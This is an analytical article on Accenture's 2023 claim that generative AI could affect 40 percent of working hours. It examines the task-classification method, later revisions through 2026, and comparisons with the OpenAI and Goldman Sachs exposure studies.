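# Accenture's 2023 estimate that generative AI could affect 40 percent of working hours

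## What the report claimed and what the 40 percent counts

Accenture's *A new era of generative AI for everyone* is a 2023 report on generative artificial intelligence (software that produces text, images or code on request) and how companies should adopt it. Accenture is a consulting and technology services firm that had 738,000 employees at the time. The report estimates that large language models could affect 40 percent of all working hours. This estimate rests on the judgements that language tasks fill 62 percent of working time in the United States and that 65 percent of that time has high potential for automation or augmentation.

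A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that is trained on text and can read and produce language. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, runs on an LLM, and Accenture named OpenAI's newer GPT-4 as an example of the systems it meant. Accenture argued that earlier AI had mostly made predictions from data or recognised images and speech, while LLMs would affect most jobs to some degree because almost everything an organisation does involves language.

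Five Accenture executives signed the report: Paul Daugherty, the chief technology officer; Bhaskar Ghosh, the chief strategy officer; Karthik Narain and Lan Guan, who led the firm's cloud business and its data and AI work; and Jim Wilson, who ran its technology research. The report was published in the second half of March 2023. Its reference list includes a Forbes article of 16 March, and Accenture (2023) announced in a press release of 30 March that it had already published the study. Some later pages, including DigitalRosh's summary *Accenture*, incorrectly date the report to May 2023, possibly because Daugherty wrote an essay about the figure for Fortune on 11 May.

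Accenture earns money by advising companies on generative AI, the technology it was assessing. The same press release introduced a 1,600-person centre for generative AI, and about a third of the report consists of advice to executives on adoption. In a statement to a US Senate forum that November, Accenture (2023) described a plan to invest $3 billion in its data and AI practice over three years. According to S&P Global (2025), the firm's bookings for generative AI work rose from $300 million in 2023 to $5.9 billion in fiscal 2025. Fairfield (2026) reported in *Accenture CEO* that more than 400 clients began their first advanced AI work with the firm in the latest fiscal year. The firm therefore stood to gain from a large number. This does not make the estimate wrong, but it matters more than usual because the estimate depends on staff judgement.

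### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Researchers who study automation usually break a job into tasks and assess what a technology could do with each one, since few technologies take over everything a worker does. In the United States, the standard source for this is O*NET, a Department of Labor database that describes what people do in nearly 1,000 occupations across the economy. Accenture combined it with employment counts from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

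The report illustrates the method with one customer service job, which Accenture divided into 13 tasks. It judged that AI could fully automate four of them, such as gathering and summarising information on why a customer is getting in touch. AI could augment another five, for example by giving the worker a summary that helps them reach a solution faster. The last four would stay mainly with people.

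*Generative AI Will Enhance — Not Erase — Customer Service Jobs*, a Harvard Business Review article by Daugherty and co-authors from the same month, named more of the tasks. It listed determining prices and collecting payments as automated, and responding to customers' problems and promoting products as augmented. Arranging customer-facing spaces and directing the organisation's operations remained human. The article also described five new tasks that the technology would create, including checks on data privacy and on whether the system had understood what the customer wanted.

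Two points from this example also apply to the headline figure. First, the share of tasks that AI could change may differ from the share of hours. AI could change nine of the 13 tasks, or 69 percent, but Accenture did not publish the time each one takes, so the share of the working day could be well above or below that. Second, a task can have high automation potential for reasons other than LLMs, as with collecting payments, which machines were doing long before 2023.

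### From two judgements to 40 percent

For the economy as a whole, Accenture did convert tasks into time. It sorted all working hours into four classes:

- *Higher potential for automation*: language tasks that an LLM could transform with reduced involvement from a worker.
- *Higher potential for augmentation*: language tasks that an LLM could transform, but with more human involvement.
- *Lower potential*: language tasks with little prospect of either.
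- *Non-language tasks*: everything else.

The first two definitions are comparative ("reduced" and "more"), and Accenture did not state where one ends and the other begins. On average, the four classes take up 31, 9, 22 and 38 percent of working time. The first three add up to the 62 percent that Accenture counted as language work. The first two add up to 40 percent, and these are the affected hours. The same result follows from multiplying the two judgements:

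0.62 × 0.65 = 0.403

An average worker with a 40-hour week would spend about 12.4 hours on tasks with automation potential and 3.6 hours on tasks with augmentation potential. Another 8.8 hours would go to language tasks that an LLM would change little, and 15.2 hours to non-language tasks.

Few jobs are close to this average. Accenture's separate figures for 19 industries and 22 groups of occupations vary widely. The last column of the table below is the sum of the automation and augmentation columns.

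| Share of working time (%) | Automation | Augmentation | Lower potential | Non-language | Affected hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 31 | 9 | 22 | 38 | 40 |
| *Industries* | | | | | |
| Banking | 54 | 12 | 24 | 10 | 66 |
| Natural resources | 20 | 5 | 11 | 64 | 25 |
| *Occupations* | | | | | |
| Office and administrative support | 57 | 6 | 14 | 23 | 63 |
| Legal | 33 | 9 | 58 | 0 | 42 |
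| Building and grounds cleaning | 9 | 0 | 7 | 84 | 9 |

Affected hours exceed half of working time in five of the 22 occupation groups: office support, sales, computing and mathematics, business and finance, and arts and media. Accenture treated every hour of legal work as language work but found high potential in only 42 percent of it, slightly above the average for all jobs. Language tasks take up less of the time in office support, 77 percent, yet a much larger share of its hours is affected. Much of the difference between occupations therefore comes from the second judgement, about what an LLM could do with each task.

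The average also depends on how many people do each kind of work. Accenture linked tasks to occupations by their share of the job, then weighted the occupations by US employment in 2021. An unweighted average of the 22 groups would be about 37 percent. The weighted figure is higher because office and sales jobs, which score near the top, employ many people. The 40 percent therefore describes the American workforce of 2021, although Accenture's introduction refers to "all working hours" without naming a country. The same judgements about tasks would produce a lower number for a country with more farming and less office work.

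### How broad the 332 tasks are

According to the notes under Accenture's charts, its researchers "manually identified 200 tasks related to language" out of 332. A total of 332 tasks is small for an entire economy. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study of chatbot use, describes how the Department of Labor's database groups about 19,000 job-specific tasks into some 2,000 detailed work activities, then into 332 intermediate work activities, and finally into 41 general ones.

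The match with the third of these levels is almost certainly not a coincidence. O*NET's list, *GWAs to IWAs*, has 332 rows, one for each intermediate activity. An earlier version of the file, *IWA Reference*, also had 332, so the count was the same before and after 2023. Accenture did not use the term "intermediate work activities", and it attributed the 332 to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which supplies the employment data. The identification therefore rests mainly on the number, but the wording of the customer service tasks also supports it, since "Directing organizational operations, activities, and procedures" is not specific to a call centre.

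If the identification is right, what Accenture called tasks were much broader units. The database's guide, *Browse by Work Activities*, describes work activities as general types of behaviour that occur in many jobs. If 19,000 tasks were spread evenly over 332 activities, each activity would cover about 57 tasks. A single judgement about "responding to customer problems or inquiries" would then apply to both a bank's fraud line and a garage's front desk, although an LLM may be very useful in one and of little use in the other. Broad units make an economy-wide estimate feasible, but they hide this variation, and one debatable judgement can shift the result for many occupations at once.

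Turning activities into hours is also difficult. Tomlinson and colleagues combined employment data with the database's ratings of how frequent and relevant each task is, and described the result as only a rough estimate of how often Americans perform each activity. Accenture must have faced a similar problem, but in its notes it mentions only the "share" of each task in an occupation, without explaining how it arrived at that share. The 62 percent is therefore less like a measurement from time sheets than its precision might suggest.

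Accenture published neither the list of 200 activities nor a margin of error. The 40 percent figure is the product of two judgements, so modest disagreement with both has a large combined effect. A more cautious team that put language work at 55 percent of working hours, and the high-potential share of that work at 55 percent, would have arrived at 30 percent instead of 40.

### What the number leaves open

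The 40 percent counts every hour spent on tasks with potential for automation or augmentation, whether an LLM would shorten a task by a few minutes or take it over completely. It does not measure hours saved. In the 40-hour week described above, 16 hours are affected. If LLMs cut the time for those tasks by a tenth, the worker would save 1.6 hours; if they cut it by half, the worker would save eight. Accenture's estimate is compatible with either outcome, and also with no savings at all if checking the LLM's output takes as long as the original work.

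Accenture wrote that LLMs *can* affect 40 percent of working hours, but it also did not say when they would, or estimate how many firms would adopt the technology or how quickly. The calculation leaves out costs, regulation and the reluctance of customers or staff. It also leaves out the new tasks from the customer service example, since it uses the hours of jobs as they existed in 2021.

The estimate does not count lost jobs. Elsewhere in the report, the executives wrote that nearly every job would feel an impact and that "some will be eliminated, most will be transformed", with many new ones to follow, but they did not put numbers on any of these groups. In his Fortune essay, *A.I. will potentially impact 40% of your working hours, according to Accenture*, Daugherty (2023) wrote that the figure "does not mean 40% of jobs will be eliminated". That is arithmetically correct. A job in which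 40 percent of the hours are affected may survive with different content, or an employer may decide that three people can now do the work of four. The estimate does not show which is more likely.

### How the publicity described it

Accenture's figures are more specific than its publicity about how the 40 percent divides between automation and augmentation. Hours with automation potential account for 31 points, more than three quarters of the total, and hours with augmentation potential account for the other 9. Automation is the larger part in all 19 industries. Augmentation is larger in only three occupational groups: computing and mathematics, architecture and engineering, and (by one point) arts and media.

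In its press release of 30 March, Accenture estimated that up to 40 percent of working hours "will be supported or augmented" by AI that works with language. The report uses "can" instead of "will". The press release's sentence also omits automation, which the report's introduction mentions along with augmentation.

Accenture could reply, on a fair reading of the notes under its charts, that it defined automation as *reduced* human involvement, not the absence of a human, and that a worker who remains partly involved is in some sense "supported". That is harder to reconcile with its customer service example, where it said AI could fully automate four tasks. The wording also affected what the public learned. A day after the press release, Business Insider India's *Maybe not friend or philosopher, but generative AI can be an advisor* (2023) repeated the "supported or augmented" sentence almost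 word for word, under a heading about AI-supported hours, and did not mention automation.

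## How tasks were classified, and how the classification changed

Accenture did not publish its criteria for judging that a task had high potential. The closest account is the methodology appendix of *Jobs of Tomorrow*, a white paper that the World Economic Forum wrote with Accenture and released in September 2023. The appendix describes a later, more detailed exercise, in which the joint team used GPT-4 to help rate 19,265 occupation-specific tasks instead of the 332 broad activities behind the original report. The procedure shows how Accenture's researchers came to separate automation from augmentation, but not exactly how they had reached 40 percent in March. It also does not confirm the 62 percent figure for language work, because *Jobs of Tomorrow* took that figure from Accenture's own report.

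### Four questions and two raters

The team asked four yes-or-no questions about each task:

- *Language*: does the task make intensive use of language, including mathematical and computer language?
- *Live exchange*: does it require people to deal with each other in real time, in person or online?
- *Non-routine work*: does it require a proactive effort to make sense of complex, unstructured information?
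- *Required human involvement*: do law, ethics or social convention call for a person, for example because of legal, financial or health risks?

People and GPT-4 each answered every question with 1 for yes or 0 for no. If both answered no to the language question, the team classed the task as non-language. For every other task, the team added up the six answers to the remaining three questions. A total of 0 meant higher potential for automation, 1 or 2 meant higher potential for augmentation, and 3 to 6 meant lower potential for either.

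The Forum published the classes of 24 example tasks but not the marks behind them, so this table shows the published classes with illustrative marks. Each pair of marks gives the human answer first and GPT-4's second.

| Language task | Live exchange | Non-routine | Human required | Total | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain information about goods or services | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 | Automation |
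| Collect data about consumer needs or opinions | 0 + 0 | 1 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 1 | Augmentation |
| Negotiate contracts or agreements | 1 + 1 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 1 | 6 | Lower potential |

In the second row, the human rater considers the task non-routine and GPT-4 does not. The World Economic Forum explained this class with the example of a survey, which software can run although a person still has to word the questions carefully and approve them. A single yes from either rater rules out automation. If both raters answer yes to one question, a further yes from either moves the task to lower potential, which takes it out of the affected hours.

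Augmentation is therefore the middle of a scale that measures how much a task needs people. None of the questions is about how much an LLM would help, but the Forum defined augmentation as a gain in human productivity, and lower potential as no significant impact. A negotiator who uses an LLM to compare two drafts of a contract may save hours, even though the task scores 6. The definition of automation also became stronger. In March, Accenture used "automation" to mean reduced human involvement, but by September the definition was that "the task will be performed by LLMs, not humans".

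Where people and GPT-4 still disagreed about a task's impact, the team wrote that it had favoured the lower score to avoid overstating the effect. But a task counted as a language task if even one rater said it was, which could only add to the affected hours. GPT-4's ratings were also not independent of the human ones. The team gave it examples of human ratings and retrained it on the answers it got wrong, so some of the agreement between them came from the training.

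Later research suggests that results depend heavily on which model rates the tasks. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) had nine models rate 1,100 combinations of task and occupation using the same rubric. The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 on an exposure scale from 0 to 1 ranged from under 0.1 percent to 38 percent, depending on the model. The models agreed much more on how jobs ranked. According to *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), Yin and colleagues found that three models agreed on only 57 to 73 percent of labels for O*NET tasks. In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025), models disagreed most about administrative and clerical tasks, a kind of work that Accenture ranked near the top. A ranking of occupations is therefore more trustworthy than an overall figure such as 40 percent.

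### From tasks to hours

The team classified 9,934 of the 19,265 tasks as language tasks and 4,646 as having high potential. The high-potential tasks make up 24 percent of all tasks, but they can take up a much larger share of hours. Suppose an economy has two occupations with 20 tasks each. The first employs 900 people, who spend 60 percent of their time on ten high-potential tasks. The second employs 100 people and has no high-potential tasks. A quarter of the 40 tasks have high potential, but they take up 54 percent of all hours.

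An occupation's share of exposed tasks can also be larger than the share of working time those tasks take up. In *Estimating time spent on work tasks*, Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) looked at massage therapists, 44 percent of whose tasks counted as exposed under an earlier method from OpenAI's researchers. Those tasks, such as keeping treatment records and referring clients, took up an estimated 16 percent of working time.

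To get from tasks to hours, the Forum's team needed to know how workers divide their time, which O*NET does not record. O*NET's *Task Ratings* cover a task's importance, relevance and frequency, with seven frequency categories from yearly or less to hourly or more. The team converted these frequencies into shares of time and scaled them to add up to 100 percent for each occupation. The appendix mentions no data on how long a task takes each time, so the conversion apparently assumes that all tasks in a job take equally long each time they are done.

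Estimating time from frequency alone can produce large errors. A worker might answer customers' questions twice a day, update records once a day and write a report once a week, which averages 2, 1 and 0.2 times a day over a five-day week. Based on frequency alone, the three tasks would take 63, 31 and 6 percent of the worker's time. If a question takes 15 minutes, an update half an hour and the report seven and a half hours, the actual shares are 20, 20 and 60 percent. An LLM that could handle only the questions and the records would appear to affect 94 percent of this worker's hours instead of 40 percent.

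*Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) makes the same assumption as Accenture and also relies on time shares from O*NET's relevance and frequency answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to estimate the missing durations by asking a language model which of two tasks takes longer on each occasion, then solving for durations that fit those rankings and fill a normal working day. Weighting tasks by time in this way replaced 11 of the 25 occupations ranked most exposed to AI and moved the top of the list from clerical towards analytical work. If the same error affects Accenture's figures, they probably overstate the impact on office support and understate the impact on analysts.

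### Occupations that fit the classes badly

Several of the white paper's results for single occupations are surprising. Paralegals spend 83 percent of their time on tasks with lower potential, nearly as much as the clergy at 84 percent. Yet much of a paralegal's work is searching, summarising and drafting legal documents, which LLMs could already help with in 2023. These tasks probably fell into the lower class because they are often non-routine and a lawyer is responsible for them. If both raters answered yes to the questions about those two traits, the total would be 4, however much time the technology saved.

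Insurance underwriters came out at 100 percent augmentation, meaning every task in the occupation scored 1 or 2. This could happen if the raters decided that financial risk calls for a person throughout the job and answered no to everything else. But credit authorizers, checkers and clerks, who also deal with financial risk, came out at 81 percent automation, the highest of any occupation. Hours in both classes count as affected, so a different answer to the question about required involvement could move most of an occupation from one class to the other without changing the total.

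Management analysts, an occupation that includes consultants of the kind Accenture employs, ranked second for automation, at 70 percent. The World Economic Forum described the most automatable jobs as routine and involving little interpersonal communication, a description that poorly fits analysts who interview and advise managers. The 68 percent figure for telemarketers is just as difficult to explain. Their work is largely live conversation, so a strict reading of the live-exchange question should have kept most of it out of the automation class. The raters may have considered whether a call needs a human caller rather than whether it currently has one.

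Software developers fall between these extremes, with 28.7 percent of their time in the automation class and 43.2 percent in augmentation. The Forum's examples included analysing data to improve operations, which it classed as automatable, and preparing instructional materials, which it classed under augmentation. The examples did not include writing code, although the white paper elsewhere cited a 56 percent gain in programmers' productivity from GitHub's Copilot, a coding assistant. The activities are general enough to fit many occupations, so it is difficult to tell what the two percentages mean for a developer's day.

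### What a model can do and what people permit

The questions measure different kinds of limit, which is part of the difficulty. The language question covers whether an LLM can handle that type of task, but not whether it would do the task well. The question about non-routine work is about capability, based on what models could do in 2023. The question about required human involvement is mostly about permission. For example, the law may require a doctor to sign a medical opinion even if a model wrote it flawlessly. The question about live exchange involves both capability and permission, since software can hold a conversation but customers, patients or pupils may want a person.

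The wording of the permission question is uncertain. In a flow chart of the procedure, the corresponding question is whether a task requires the worker "to validate outputs with small and medium-sized enterprises". This is almost certainly an editing error for "subject-matter experts", which has the same abbreviation, SME. Even with that correction, the chart's question concerns reliability and has little to do with law or custom. The chart labels its questions as prompts, so GPT-4 may have received this version instead of the question described in the text.

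Limits on capability recede as models improve, but limits on permission depend on laws, professional rules and public attitudes, which may change much more slowly or become more restrictive. Two tasks with the same total can therefore need very different forecasts. One may score 2 because it was too complex for GPT-4, and the other because a regulator requires a human to make the decision.

### January 2024: a similar total with a different split

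Accenture published its first revision in January 2024. In *Work, workforce, workers*, Shook and Daugherty estimated that generative AI could automate or augment 44 percent of US working hours. They extended the estimate to 22 countries, with figures ranging from 31 percent in India to 47 percent in the United Kingdom, and attributed the higher figures to larger numbers of knowledge and language workers.

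The US total rose by only four points, but the split between automation and augmentation changed much more. Automation had accounted for 31 of the original 40 points. In the new estimate, each accounted for a little over 20. The change was clearest in banking, where the total rose from 66 to 67 percent while the split went from 54 points of automation and 12 of augmentation to almost even.

The method is a more plausible cause of this change than better technology or new definitions. LLMs did not become worse at working alone during those ten months, and Accenture had not changed its definitions of the two classes. Shook and Daugherty described the task ratings as a "Human+Machine" identification. According to Scoop's *Responsible Gen AI Adoption Could Add An Extra Of 4.5 Trillion*, Accenture tagged tasks by machine learning with human verification for a related study of four Asia-Pacific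 economies. The Forum's white paper had mentioned that an extension to more than ten other countries was in progress, so the 2024 estimate may well have used the same scoring. Under that scoring, a single yes moves a task from automation to augmentation.

Some industry totals also changed considerably, with capital markets rising from 54 to 72 percent and energy falling from 52 to 39 percent. The 2023 chart used American employment, while the 2024 chart may cover all 22 countries, so geography could explain part of these changes.

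### 2026: agents and robots

By March 2026, Accenture was estimating the effect of a much wider set of technologies. In *The age of co-intelligence*, Crowley, Close and colleagues, working with the Wharton School, expected AI agents to affect more than 50 percent of working hours on average across 18 industries. The analysis covered about 60 agents, meaning systems that can carry out several steps towards a goal, of which 35 were software and 25 were robots. The estimate could now include physical work, which the 2023 method had excluded as non-language.

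The 2023 method counted either all of a task's hours or none. In the new method, an LLM matched descriptions of about 300 tasks with descriptions of the agents and estimated what share of each task's time the agents could take over. Experts then reviewed the results. If agents could do four hours of a ten-hour task, the new method would count four hours where the old one might have counted ten. This change alone could lower the total, while adding robots would raise it.

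The choice of agents also helped determine the result. Crowley and colleagues began with agents from Accenture's own projects and added more when they found tasks that the existing ones did not cover well. This method is reasonable for planning what a company might build, but it has a weakness as a measure of what technology can do, because a gap in coverage could lead them to add an agent instead of lowering the estimate.

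In April, Accenture's *Generating impact* put the share of UK working hours that AI could enable at 82 percent, up from 47 percent in 2024, and attributed the increase to agents. The 82 percent covers both digital and physical AI, and combines hours with existing evidence of AI use and hours with only theoretical potential. The researchers assessed tasks on five human inputs: judgement, unpredictability, accountability, implicit knowledge and risk. In a 2026 press release, *Widespread AI Adoption in the UK Has Yet to Scale into Productivity*, Accenture compared the 82 percent directly with the 2024 figure without mentioning that the total now included physical AI.

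| Published | Affected hours | Coverage | Technology | How Accenture rated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 40% | US | LLMs | 332 activities, language tasks identified by hand |
| January 2024 | 44% | US, with 21 other countries | Generative AI | People and machine learning |
| March 2026 | Over 50% | Average of 18 industries | About 60 software agents and robots | An LLM estimated shares of about 300 tasks, experts reviewed them |
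| April 2026 | 82% | UK | Digital and physical AI | Five human inputs and evidence of use |

These figures do not form a series. Under the 2023 definitions, the share of hours affected could not exceed the share spent on language work, which was 62 percent in the United States. Even a perfect LLM would not have raised the British figure to 82 percent unless Britain had far more language work than the United States. The largest gap between the two 2026 estimates is more than 30 points, although Accenture published them within a month and both included robots. The difference between the two countries probably explains little of this gap, since the British figure was only three points above the American one in 2024.

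Some of the increase since 2023 surely reflects better AI. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* tested how its scores would change with earlier models, and the results were consistent with exposure rising as AI improves. To isolate that effect, Accenture would have to apply one method to the same tasks in the same country, using the technology of both 2024 and 2026. Its method notes describe no such comparison, so we don't know how much of the 35-point rise in the UK figure comes from better models and how much from a broader definition.

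## Comparison with the OpenAI and Goldman Sachs studies

In March 2023, two other teams published estimates of how generative AI could affect American work. One team came from OpenAI, the research organisation OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania, and the other from the investment bank Goldman Sachs. Both used O*NET, as Accenture did. The OpenAI team estimated that about 15 percent of tasks were exposed, or 47 to 56 percent with added software, while Goldman estimated that 25 percent of work was. These numbers differ from Accenture's 40 percent largely because each team defined exposure differently.

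### OpenAI: tasks that would take half the time

In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou, Manning and colleagues counted a task as exposed if access to an LLM could cut the time it takes by at least half at equal quality. Quality counted as equal if the person receiving the work would not notice or care that an LLM had helped. The researchers called the 50 percent threshold somewhat arbitrary, but set it high because they expected real savings to fall short of their estimates.

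Raters sorted tasks into three classes:

- *E0, no exposure*: an LLM would not halve the time, or would lower the quality.
- *E1, direct exposure*: an LLM could halve the time through a simple interface such as ChatGPT.
- *E2, exposure with added software*: an LLM alone would not be enough, but software built on top of it could halve the time. One example was a tool that searches past legal cases and drafts research memos.

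A separate label, E3, covered tasks that need image capabilities, but the team merged it with E2 in its analysis. It then calculated three measures for each occupation, where E1 and E2 stand for the share of tasks in each class:

α = E1

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

ζ = E1 + E2

An occupation with 20 equally weighted tasks, of which three are E1, seven are E2 and ten are E0, has an α of 15 percent, a β of 32.5 percent and a ζ of 50 percent. These values are close to the averages in the study. Human raters put 15 percent of all tasks in E1 and 47 percent in E1 or E2. The corresponding figures for GPT-4's ratings were 14 and 56 percent.

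The OpenAI study's best-known figures are that about 80 percent of US workers were in occupations with at least 10 percent of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent were in occupations with at least half exposed. These figures use β, which counts a task fully if an LLM alone could halve the time it takes, and as half a task if that would require added software (E2). "Half of their tasks" is therefore a loose description. An occupation made up entirely of E2 tasks has a β of 50 percent, although an LLM alone would not halve the time for any of them.

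The result depends heavily on how exposure is measured. In the human ratings, 3 percent of workers had over half their tasks exposed to an LLM alone, but up to 49 percent did when exposure through added software was counted in full. The version of *GPTs are GPTs* published in *Science* in 2024 lowered these figures to 1.8 percent and just over 46 percent of jobs.

The human raters were the researchers themselves and contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. They mostly rated detailed work activities, often without knowing the occupation, while GPT-4 rated every task together with its occupation. Humans and GPT-4 agreed on 82 percent of tasks when the choice was between E0 and any exposure, with a correlation of 0.65. For E1 alone they agreed on 81 percent, but the correlation was only 0.22. Most tasks are not E1, so two raters can agree often simply by not assigning that label.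 The published figures imply that only about 5 percent of all tasks received the E1 label from both humans and GPT-4. The two estimates of roughly 15 percent therefore refer largely to different tasks.

OpenAI sells the technology that its researchers were assessing, a conflict of interest much like Accenture's. Unlike Accenture, though, the team published its full instructions to raters and its scores, so others can test them. *Who Counts as Exposed?*, for instance, used seven newer models to rate the tasks again, this time assuming a 2026 chatbot that can browse the web and use office software. Six of the seven sets of ratings showed more direct exposure than GPT-4's. All seven put between 12 and 24 percent of tasks in the classes that depend on added software or images, down from 41 percent.

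### Goldman Sachs: 13 kinds of work and a difficulty limit

In *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, Goldman economists Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues (2023) started from 39 O*NET work activities and selected 13 that generative AI might automate, based on their review of earlier research. The 13 include getting information, analysing data, scheduling, recording information and performing administrative activities. These categories are even broader than the 332 activities behind Accenture's estimate. The economists did not estimate how much time AI would save on each task.

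O*NET rates the level at which an occupation performs each activity from 1 to 7, and Goldman's economists assumed that AI could handle work up to level 4. For analysing data, level 4 is working out the interest cost of financing a new building. Analysing the cost of medical care at all US hospitals is level 6, so Goldman excluded it. Goldman averaged the results for each occupation, giving more weight to important and complex tasks, and assumed that AI could not automate occupations with a lot of outdoor or physical work.

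Goldman Sachs estimated that about two thirds of US jobs were exposed to AI automation to some degree, and that AI could automate between a quarter and half of the workload in most of the exposed occupations. After weighting by employment, it estimated that AI could automate a quarter of current work tasks.

Raising the difficulty limit has little effect on this estimate. In Goldman's scenarios, the exposed share fell to 14 percent with much less powerful AI but rose only to 27 percent with much more powerful AI. It rose to 35 percent when AI could work with robots on physical tasks. The estimate is therefore limited mostly by the choice of 13 activities and the exclusion of physical jobs, and even large improvements in LLMs since 2023 would barely change it under this method.

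Goldman also sorted jobs by how much of their work was exposed. It assumed, "for illustration", that AI would probably replace jobs with at least 50 percent exposure, complement those with 10 to 49 percent and leave the rest unaffected. These groups made up 7, 63 and 30 percent of US employment. Under these cutoffs, one occupation could be classed as replaced and another as complemented even if their tasks were nearly identical. Accenture classified individual tasks rather than whole jobs.

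Only Goldman used its exposure estimates to forecast economic effects. It estimated that widespread adoption could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth for ten years, with a range of 0.3 to 3.0 points across scenarios. Worldwide, it estimated that AI could automate 18 percent of work, expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation, and eventually raise annual GDP by 7 percent. The 300 million figure is the total amount of work AI might do, expressed as full-time jobs, and is not a forecast of layoffs.

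The global figures are hard to reconstruct. Eighteen percent of the world's more than three billion workers would be over 500 million, not 300 million. Goldman's global productivity boost of 1.4 points a year would compound to about 15 percent over a decade, twice the GDP figure. The calculations may cover only some countries, but the text does not explain the gaps. Goldman considered the results too uncertain to include in its main economic forecasts at the time. It did include them later, when Goldman's *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* used the same 25 percent to forecast an extra 0.4 points of US growth by 2034.

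### Goldman's later estimates of job losses

Goldman Sachs has revised how many workers it expects AI to displace but kept its 25 percent figure. Its *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (March 2026) repeated the 25 percent and 300 million figures, but described the 25 percent as a share of work hours. The 2023 method weighted tasks by importance and complexity, not time, so the new wording makes the figure sound more like Accenture's than it is.

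Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that AI would displace 7 percent of workers. In August 2025, its *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* put the figure at 6 to 7 percent, with a range of 3 to 14 percent. By then, its economists had examined more than 800 occupations for traits such as how repetitive the tasks are and how serious an error would be. They also estimated that only 2.5 percent of US employment would be at risk if existing uses of AI spread across the economy.

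By June 2026 the figure was over 9 percent, or about 15 million workers over ten years. Goldman had switched from measuring the number of unemployed people to measuring the flow of workers out of jobs, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026). Goldman now assumes that each 1 percent gain in productivity from technology raises the rate of job destruction by 0.5 to 0.6 percent. It expects AI to raise productivity by 15 percent, which gives 7.5 to 9 percent. It had used the same 15 percent in 2025, so the increase comes from the change of method and not from a higher estimate of AI's effect on productivity.

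"Eliminate" is also too strong a word for what Goldman forecast. Joseph Briggs said in the Goldman Sachs podcast *How will AI impact the labor market* that he expected new jobs to absorb the displaced workers and unemployment to rise by less than one percentage point in any year. In his somewhat gloomier October note, he kept the estimate of up to 9 percent, added a 3 percent drag on employment from slower hiring, and warned that a recession would probably speed up the losses, according to *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

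### Whether the headline numbers conflict

The table compares the methods of the three studies as they stood in 2023.

| | Accenture | Eloundou and colleagues | Hatzius and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit counted | Working hours | Tasks, and workers by share of tasks | Workload, weighted by importance and complexity |
| Test for a task | An LLM could transform it, with reduced or more human involvement | An LLM could at least halve the time at equal quality | It belongs to one of 13 activities, at difficulty 4 or below, in a job that is not mainly physical or outdoors |
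| Raters | Accenture's researchers | The authors, contractors and GPT-4 | Goldman's economists |
| Added software | Not specified | Excluded, half counted or fully counted | No separate treatment |
| Automation separate from augmentation | Yes, by task | No | Only by job, using thresholds |
| Economic forecast | No | No | Productivity and GDP |
| Public method | Class definitions and group results | Full rating instructions and task scores | Activities, difficulty limit and group results |

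Accenture's 40 percent, the OpenAI team's 15 or 47 percent and Goldman's 25 percent do not contradict each other, because the studies used different criteria for which tasks to count. If an LLM cut the time needed to write a report by a quarter, Accenture could count all the hours spent on that report, while the OpenAI team would count none. Goldman's list includes monitoring equipment through sensors, which involves little language work, so its 25 percent is not simply a subset of Accenture's 40.

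The tests can give very different results for contract negotiation. The OpenAI study used it as an example of E2, because each side could give its position to an LLM that helps resolve the dispute. The World Economic Forum and Accenture later classed it as having lower potential. None of Goldman's 13 activities covers it.

For the same reason, the numbers do not confirm each other either. Accenture's 40 percent is fairly close to the OpenAI team's 47 percent, but the latter depends on software that may not have existed in 2023. If Accenture meant an LLM on its own, its figure should be compared with the team's 15 percent, and it would have to include many hours on tasks that an LLM speeds up by less than half. Accenture specified neither the software nor the size of the speed-up, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap such tasks explain.

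The OpenAI and Goldman results can be compared more directly, since both teams used cut-offs of 10 and 50 percent. The OpenAI team placed 80 percent of workers above the lower cut-off and 19 percent above the higher one, while Goldman's figures were 70 and 7 percent. The two teams roughly agree on how many jobs AI could affect, but the OpenAI team found nearly three times as many with heavy exposure. Goldman treated heavy exposure as likely replacement, while the OpenAI team did not distinguish between helping workers and displacing them.

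### Legal work and office support

All three studies rate office and administrative support as highly exposed. Accenture put 63 percent of the group's hours in the affected classes, and Goldman estimated that 46 percent of its work could be automated, the highest share among Goldman's 22 groups. The OpenAI paper gives no average for the group, but GPT-4 rated several of its occupations among the most exposed. Correspondence clerks and proofreaders scored above 90 percent with an LLM alone, and legal secretaries reached 100 percent with added software. Routine paperwork, scheduling and record-keeping are easy to classify as exposed under any of the three tests because they consist largely of language, offer large time savings and are not very difficult.

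The studies disagree more about legal work. Accenture put legal exposure at 42 percent, compared with an average of 40. Goldman put it at 44 percent, the second-highest of any group, compared with an average of 25. Using the OpenAI team's scores, *Who Counts as Exposed?* calculated a β of 0.49 for legal occupations, compared with about 0.35 for all occupations. Legal exposure is thus 1.05 times the average in Accenture's study, about 1.8 times in Goldman's and 1.4 times in the OpenAI team's. Differences in units could explain why one study's numbers are higher overall, but not why legal work is well above average in the other two studies and close to average in Accenture's.

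The studies' ratings of legal work probably differ because each team treated human responsibility differently. The OpenAI team classed prescribing medication as E2 even though a person must make the final decision, so a lawyer's duty to check a document would not rule out exposure. Goldman excluded legal work only if it was too difficult. It counted interpreting how foreign tax laws apply to US exports, which was level 4, but not ruling on a complicated court motion, which was level 6. Accenture's later scoring rules lowered a task's potential if law or convention required a person. If Accenture made a similar judgement in March 2023, that would explain why it rated legal work so close to the average.

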